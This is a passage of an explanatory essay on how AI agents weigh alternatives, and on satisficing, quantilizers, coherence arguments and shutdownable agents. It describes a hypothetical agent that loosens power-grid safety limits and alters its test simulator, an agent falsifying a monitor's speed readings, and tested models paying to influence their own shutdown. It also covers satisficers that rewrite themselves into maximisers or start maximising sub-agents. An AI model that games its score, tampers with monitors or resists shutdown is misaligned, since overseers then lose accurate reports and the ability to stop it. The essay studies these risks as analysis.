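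The probabilities may not have contributed much either. In a version with fewer samples, Liu and colleagues treated all values as equally likely, and accuracy fell only from 60% to 58% for GPT-4, but from 41% to 33% for Claude 3. For GPT-4, at least, comparing the options under many different states seems to have mattered more than getting the odds right.

DeLLMa makes one decision at a time. *PlanU* (2025) tested it with Mistral-7B, a small model, on block-stacking puzzles in which actions had uncertain results. DeLLMa beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning on two-step puzzles but became much less accurate as the number of steps grew. *PlanU*'s own method, which is designed for sequences of actions, stayed accurate.

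A more recent successor, *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026), takes most decisions away from the language model. It uses records of an agent's past conversations to estimate how likely each result of each move is, and adds a stated cost for every move. A standard algorithm then works out the best move in each situation. A program makes those moves, and the language model handles only what the program can't, including new situations.

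Their main test was telephone support, where an agent must find out why a customer's phone doesn't work. In a simplified example, one fault has a probability of 0.75 and takes one turn to check, another has a probability of 0.5 and takes one turn, and a third has a probability of 0.5 and takes two. The rule from the section on when to stop is to check them in order of probability per turn, highest first. Over eight past customers, this order takes 21 turns, compared with 22 to 30 for any other.

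Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, solved 29% of the support tasks alone and 96% with the program, which also cut its model calls by 93%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 96% alone, and with the program it solved two more tasks and cut its calls and cost by about 98%. The customers in these tests were language models, which may vary less than real people.

On its own, Qwen usually failed by handing the customer to a human before finishing the list of checks it had been given. Vatsa and Eiers report that making every check, in almost any order, was enough to produce most of Qwen's gain. In a simulated coding task, they also asked a model for its probabilities and gave these to the algorithm. The algorithm then decided as well as it did with the true probabilities, and better than the model did alone, so the model's probabilities were good enough but it used them badly.

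Neither method can add an option to the list. DeLLMa chooses only among options the user supplies, so even a perfect calculation would roll back the slow service if the user hadn't listed asking as an option. Vatsa and Eiers' program returns unfamiliar situations to the model, but if a familiar situation is missing a move, the program will omit that move every time. The program did handle faults that never appeared in its data, because the written support guide already contained checks for them. The method helped little when the work was mostly writing, as in fixing bugs in the mathematics library SymPy.

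### Looking for reasons not to act

An agent can also consider more hypotheses about a single action. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that holds back any action that would change something, such as a payment or a deletion. The agent first states what the action should achieve and lists specific ways the action could be wrong. It then looks for evidence, using actions that change nothing. If the evidence confirms any of its suspicions, it drafts a different action. For example, an agent about to split a dinner bill among everyone invited might suspect that someone didn't come, and find a message in which one guest cancelled.

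Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% of the harder AppWorld tasks without checks and 84.7% with this method. Another method, which looks for evidence that an action's requirements are met, reached 63.5% when Oh and colleagues reconstructed it and 69.8% in its developers' own tests.

Oh and colleagues then varied the question the agent asked and whether it had to write its concerns down before checking, this time with the model's extended reasoning turned off:

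| Question | Concerns written down first | Concerns formed while checking |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking how the action could be wrong made almost no difference unless the agent committed to a list of concerns in advance. Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent raising and checking concerns at the same time favours those it expects to settle easily.

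On three of the four models, agents using the method completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as a basic agent and cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much. The gain was smallest for GLM-5.3-Flash, which was already the best of the four. Its completion rate rose from 77.5% to 83.5%.

The agent also left fewer necessary changes undone, 16.1 per 100 tasks compared with 24.9 under the alternative method. This is surprising, because checking a proposed action can't directly reveal one that nobody proposed. Part of the explanation may be that the agent sometimes noticed unfinished work when it checked the action that declares the task finished. It rejected that action in 20.7% of the tasks it went on to fail and in only 2.9% of those it completed.

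Refutation is better at catching harmful options than second-best ones. An agent about to restart the slow service might suspect that the service holds unsaved data, check, and decide not to restart it. An agent about to roll back would probably find nothing wrong, since a rollback is safe and usually works, so it would go ahead without comparing the rollback with asking.

### Keeping a record of rival hypotheses

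In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) require an agent to register each hypothesis with a probability. The agent can change that probability only by attaching evidence, and can declare the hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below. They gave GPT-5.5 three questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours and why. In one run, it registered 16 hypotheses and settled or shelved all of them. An agent that made plans but had no register spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating a belief.

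That contrast is partly due to the setup, because only the first agent had a tool for recording its beliefs. Takahara and Mizoguchi ran each agent three times and didn't measure whether the register led to more accurate answers. A tidy record doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Similarly, in an earlier experiment, giving agents most of a successful trace seldom helped them identify ions or molecules. The agent also chose its own probabilities and vouched for its own evidence. Every hypothesis it first rated above 0.7 ended up supported, which could mean either that its first guesses were good or that it didn't test them hard enough. GPT-4.1, a weaker model, registered an average of four hypotheses per run, compared with 14.7 for GPT-5.5.

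*Track, Rank, Crack* (Liu, 2026) did measure accuracy. After every step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to update a list of confirmed facts, a ranking of possible answers and a list of open questions, and search for whatever would settle the most important question. On 405 questions that each required four linked facts, a basic agent gave exactly the right answer 42.0% of the time. An agent that kept only the list of facts scored 49.9%. Adding the ranking changed that to 48.9%, adding the open questions instead changed it to 47.7%, and adding both raised it to 53.1%, at 1.33 times the cost of the basic agent. Ranking possible answers therefore improved on listing facts only when the agent also listed open questions. This fits the earlier experiments on hidden faults, in which naming two causes helped much less than stating what each one predicted.

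### Training an agent to probe

A developer can also reward good outcomes and let the agent learn how widely to search. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained Qwen3-30B to sell a product to one of three buyers, each with a hidden budget. The seller could send only seven messages in total. All three buyers opened with low offers that revealed nothing about their budgets. The reward was the seller's profit as a share of its profit at the list price, with a penalty for breaking the rules, such as offering to sell below cost.

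In one example, the product had a list price of $34.99 and cost the seller $18.75. The untrained model wrote to only one of the three buyers and sold for $19.00. The trained model asked all three for the full price. One raised its offer from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the model accepted.

The averages are less tidy than the example:

| Seller | Average reward | Buyers contacted | Share of deals made with the richest buyer |
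|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | −0.15 | 2.39 | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.58 | 2.47 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.12 | 2.94 | 38.2% |

Training hardly changed how many buyers the model contacted. GPT-5.1 contacted nearly all of them but usually sold to the wrong one. The trained model had learned to get useful information from each contact by holding to a high price and seeing which buyers moved towards it.

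In a second test with five buyers, who could open with any offer, the trained model scored 0.54 against GPT-5.1's 0.40, a smaller lead than in the first test. The trained model closed 71% of sales and GPT-5.1 closed 95%, so a seller who badly needed a deal might prefer GPT-5.1. The highest opening offer now came from the richest buyer 64% of the time. GPT-5.1 with its reasoning turned off contacted 1.1 buyers on average, yet 69% of its deals were with the richest, close to the trained model's 71%. When the first look at each option is that informative, an agent can find the best one without examining many closely.

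### When is another alternative worth it?

Searching longer can leave an agent with no time to answer. In the version of Liu's scaffold without a deadline, the agent ran out of its 20 turns on a quarter of the four-step questions. In 92% of those runs, the right answer was already somewhere in its record. Liu then added a prompt that told the agent to stop searching and answer at a set turn, provided it had confirmed at least two facts:

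| Turn at which the prompt appeared | Right answers | Ran out of turns | Right when it did answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48.1% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| 14 | 53.1% | 11.1% | 58.9% |
| Never | 49.1% | 24.7% | 64.6% |

The prompt at turn 14 produced about 16 more right answers than no prompt, but also about 40 more wrong answers where the agent would otherwise have given none. It is therefore an improvement only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than about 0.4 times the benefit of a right one. That may be true of a quiz but not of a medical diagnosis. The same prompt did not help the basic agent, which stayed at 42%.

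More options can also lead an agent to a worse choice, as when longer search results led shopping agents to worse purchases. Widening the consideration set is worthwhile when

f × g − m × l > c

where f is the chance that the agent finds a better option and takes it, g is the average gain when it does, m is the chance that it switches to a worse option, l is the average loss from that, and c is the cost of looking.

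Suppose the agent with the slow service is about to roll back, and a longer list makes it also consider asking and restarting. If it then asks half the time, it gains 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 on average. But if it also underestimates the risk to the data and restarts one time in ten, it loses 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so the list leaves it worse off. If the agent was instead about to restart, asking half the time gains it 0.5 × 10.4 = 5.2, and restarting one time in ten loses nothing because it would have restarted anyway.

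The reasons for considering more options are therefore strongest just before an action that could do serious harm, which is where Oh and colleagues place their checks. They are weak when the first option is safe and nearly as good as the best, or when the agent can't judge how good the other options are. A developer can estimate f and m by running the agent with and without the extra step on tasks with known answers, then counting how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. On the four-step questions, Liu's full scaffold got 59 right that the basic agent missed, and missed 14 that the basic agent got right.

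## Is an agent that settles for good enough safer than a maximiser?

Earlier sections counted it as a loss when an agent missed a better option. That makes sense only if the agent's utility function ranks the options correctly. If the function is slightly wrong, the top-scoring option often scores highest because of the error, so an agent that searches less may do less harm.

### When the score is wrong

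Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, mentions a program that learned to get its highest score in the boat-racing game Coastrunners by driving in a small circle and repeatedly hitting the same boost, without finishing the race. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a more dangerous case. A coding agent maintains a power grid's software, and its designers reward it for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes risk a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to cause one, because even getting a software change accepted takes skill.

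Suppose the designers of the agent with the slow web service score it on the speed that the monitoring software reports. Of the plans that engineers might propose, one in 10,000 alters the monitor so that it reports a false speed, and this plan scores highest. One plan in ten, including this one, passes the agent's threshold. If plans occur to the agent as often as engineers would propose them, the risk depends on how it chooses:

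| How the agent chooses | Chance that it alters the monitor |
|---|---|
| Takes the first plan it thinks of | 0.01% |
| Takes the first plan that passes the threshold | 0.1% |
| Takes the best of 10 plans | 0.1% |
| Takes the best of 10,000 plans | 63% |
| Takes the best of all plans | 100% |

The satisficing agent is far safer than the maximiser, but so is an agent that compares ten plans and takes the best. The risk depends on how selective the agent is, and a demanding threshold can be as risky as comparing many plans. If only one plan in 5,000 passed the threshold, half of the passing plans would alter the monitor, so the satisficing agent would alter it half the time.

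Designers can correct any loophole they know about, but there may be too many to find. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a score that keeps a very capable agent safe must contain at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about what the designers want. Here p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far a safe result is above what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. If a safe result is worth 0.5, an arbitrary objective yields 0.001 and p is one in a billion, then D is about 4 and the score needs 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 billion such choices.

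The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. But a person who objects to one false report would object to most of them. Marklund and colleagues also cover groups of similar outcomes. The requirement could be much smaller for groups, because an agent may be far more likely to reach some outcome in a group than any particular one, but they argue that it would often stay large in practice.

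They also prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law", that for any amount of information, there is some score and some limited strength of optimisation with which an agent does better than an uninformed one. The law doesn't tell designers how to find the right strength.

### Why a threshold may not be enough

A threshold rules out bad options, but it doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that one acceptable option may be to become a maximiser. In the paper's example, an agent values paperclips and is content once it expects to have nine. A maximiser with the same values would expect at least as many paperclips as the satisficing agent, unless others punished it for being a maximiser. If the agent can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be easier than working out a complicated plan of its own.

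A reader supplied a case in which an agent can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself. Sally, who also wants to expect nine paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so she expects 8.5 before the toss. As a maximiser she would take the 10, so she expects 9. Sally could also reach 9 by planning the whole show in advance, but she would then be acting as a maximiser.

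Armstrong concluded that satisficing agents are likely to be as dangerous as maximisers unless something specifically stops them from becoming maximisers. He showed that such an agent can find this change acceptable, but not that it will think of it before some harmless plan. An agent already above its threshold has no need to change. But a language-model agent may be able to start a second agent with one command and tell it to get the highest score it can, so a plan like this may not be hard to think of.

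One alternative is to cap utility at nine paperclips, so that any more add nothing. An agent with a threshold on the expected number of paperclips would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. With capped utility, that gamble is almost worthless. But the agent is now maximising its capped utility, so it can always do slightly better by making itself surer that it has nine, for example by counting them again.

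*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that aim for a set expected value instead of the highest one. Many plans can have the same expected value, so the agent still needs a safe way to choose among them. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose changing the goal as well, so that agents "softly" maximise people's long-term ability to pursue a wide range of goals.

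### Drawing at random from trusted actions

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) specifies both where the options come from and how the agent picks one. It starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human engineer might take, ranks them by expected utility, and draws at random from the top fraction q. The agent in the table that takes the first plan to pass the threshold is a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

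Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer discards the lower-ranked actions, which leaves a total probability of q, and divides by q so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the expected harm from action a that the utility function leaves out, where h(a) is never negative. Multiplying by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

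Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, even if the designer doesn't know what the harm might be. If a person doing the job would cause a disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause one at most once in 100,000 times.

The bound is weak if the trusted distribution often causes harm. If people cause the harm one time in 20, the bound for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is one in two. The bound also requires that hidden benefits can't offset hidden harms. Suppose one trusted action in 100 does 1,000 units of hidden harm and another does 1,000 units of hidden good, so they cancel out on average. The same quantilizer might keep the harmful action and discard the beneficial one, for an expected harm of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or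 bad, only imitating the trusted distribution exactly has a guarantee. In *When to use quantilization*, he considers the assumption of arbitrarily good or bad effects the appropriate one for fully general, autonomous tasks.

Long tasks are also a problem. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual steps, each with a probability of 1 in 100 under the trusted distribution, so the disaster has a probability of 1 in a million. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 could take each with probability 1 in 10, which makes the disaster 1,000 times as likely. Drawing a whole plan at once lowers the bound to 1 in 100,000, but the agent can't adapt its plan step by step without losing the guarantee. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming that the costs are independent.

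*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer takes a lot of computation, and that it is more dangerous than the model supplying its trusted distribution to the extent that it is more powerful. With q = 0.001, an agent has to sample about 1,000 plans to find one in the top 0.1%, and the bound allows up to 1,000 times the original risk.

Quantilizers partly answer Armstrong's objection. Taylor developed them at the research institute MIRI, whose announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), points out that a quantilizer will avoid handing over to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under its trusted distribution. However, engineers now delegate a lot of work to AI agents, so handing over might not be bizarre under a distribution based on engineers' behaviour.

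Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the trusted distribution. Agents trained to maximise a flawed score got high scores but performed badly by the true measure, and quantilizers outperformed them on all three tasks. Quantilizers did clearly better than imitation of the human players only at controlling a hopping robot, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation at a driving task and at video pinball, the only task to which the bound applied.

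### Does inconsistency cost an agent enough to change it?

An agent that is built not to maximise might still have a reason to become a maximiser. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it holds A, a trader can charge it $1 each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The agent again holds A but has lost $3. Philosophers call this a money pump, and Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* uses such cases to argue that rational agents must avoid cyclic preferences.

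*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites Chadwick and colleagues, who observed that money pumps can exploit language models' inconsistent preferences. It also cites Tak and colleagues, who found that models often broke von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but complied much better when they reasoned for longer. Buchanan and Foster point out that a money pump takes money from the person the model acts for, which gives users and developers a reason to remove the inconsistency even if the model has no reason to.

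Some AI safety researchers have concluded that advanced agents will become expected-utility maximisers, because any other agent risks choosing a plan that is worse by its own standards. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes agents that satisfy its axioms, but doesn't prove that other agents lose anything. The complete class theorem, also often cited, does concern plans that are worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that the agent can rank all its options.

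An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose the egg. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have what he calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent your preferences.

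A trader might exploit the gap by getting you to swap the egg plus a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. You would lose a dollar, but your preferences wouldn't force you to make both swaps. Thornley proposes refusing any option worse than one you have already turned down. He proves that this rule never requires you to act against your preferences if you know which offers are coming, you can plan ahead, and your preferences are transitive (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you also prefer A to C). Real agents seldom know which offers are coming. The rule also makes your later choices look more like those of an agent with a complete ranking, since after the first swap you would keep the album as if you preferred it to the egg.

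*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) treats coherence arguments as evidence of a pressure on agents rather than proof of what agents must become. The finding that more reasoning makes models more consistent fits this view. But being consistent about the options it considers doesn't make an agent look for more of them. Even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes, so consistency alone doesn't make an agent dangerous.

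### Agents with no preference about when they stop

An agent that wants to achieve as much as possible may resist being shut down, because it can achieve more while running. To prevent this, Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes deliberately giving the agent a preferential gap, so that it has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. He proves that, under some other conditions, this agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to be shut down at each time. It still does its work as well as it can rather than settling for good enough, but it has no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

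*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, updated in October 2026, reports tests of this idea on four small open models. During training, a model got less reward for choosing a shutdown time the more often it had chosen that time in a series of 32 answers, so the models learned to vary their choice. In a typical test question, there was a 65% chance of early shutdown, with work scoring 3, and a 35% chance of late shutdown, with work scoring 9. The model could write a script to cut the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the time spent would lower both scores by 2. A maximiser of expected score would write the script, because it raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but the agent Thornley describes would not, because its work would score lower whenever shutdown came.

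The table shows how often the models paid to influence shutdown. In the "small gain" questions, doing so raised the expected score by 0.25 to 0.6:

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, new training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
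| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The new training helped, but in the main test all four models still influenced shutdown about two thirds of the time or more even when it made their work worse. When it improved their work, they still influenced shutdown in at least 95% of answers, so they weren't simply choosing more randomly. The questions only described shutdown, so the test doesn't show what an agent would do if someone were really about to switch it off.

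The design also leaves open a version of Armstrong's problem. Such an agent will start other agents if doing so looks useful no matter when it is shut down. The researchers reply that exact copies would be equally neutral about shutdown, and that making a capable agent without this neutrality would probably take further training, which people could notice.

Theorems about whether agents resist shutdown may not apply directly to current models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the assumptions behind Thornley's earlier results on why agents resist shutdown. One assumption is that an agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Language models can break this assumption. For example, adding a plainly worse investment changed how strongly they preferred one of the others.

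### Harmless until it has the idea

An agent that would alter the monitor if it thought of doing so is harmless only as long as the idea doesn't occur to it, which is a weak form of safety. If the idea occurs in one run in 10,000, it will occur about 100 times in a million runs. Longer reasoning may make it occur more often, just as gpt-oss-120b used a larger share of the planted solutions it saw on command-line tasks when it reasoned more. Someone else can also suggest the plan in a message or on a web page the agent reads. To find out whether an agent would reject a harmful plan, an observer therefore has to mention the plan to it in a test environment, where carrying it out does no damage.

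Overlooking an option does harm when that option is to ask or to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that language-model agents are safer when they selectively quit tasks. A quantilizer doesn't solve this problem, because it limits how often it takes good actions as well as bad ones. If engineers ask the operator one time in 1,000, a quantilizer based on their behaviour with q = 0.1 asks at most one time in 100, however highly asking scores.

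A designer can have the scaffold add "ask the operator" and "stop" to every list of options, which adds no harmful options. But if the score counts only how soon the service is fast again, asking will score badly because it takes time. The scaffold then has to require the agent to ask before a restart, not just offer it the choice.
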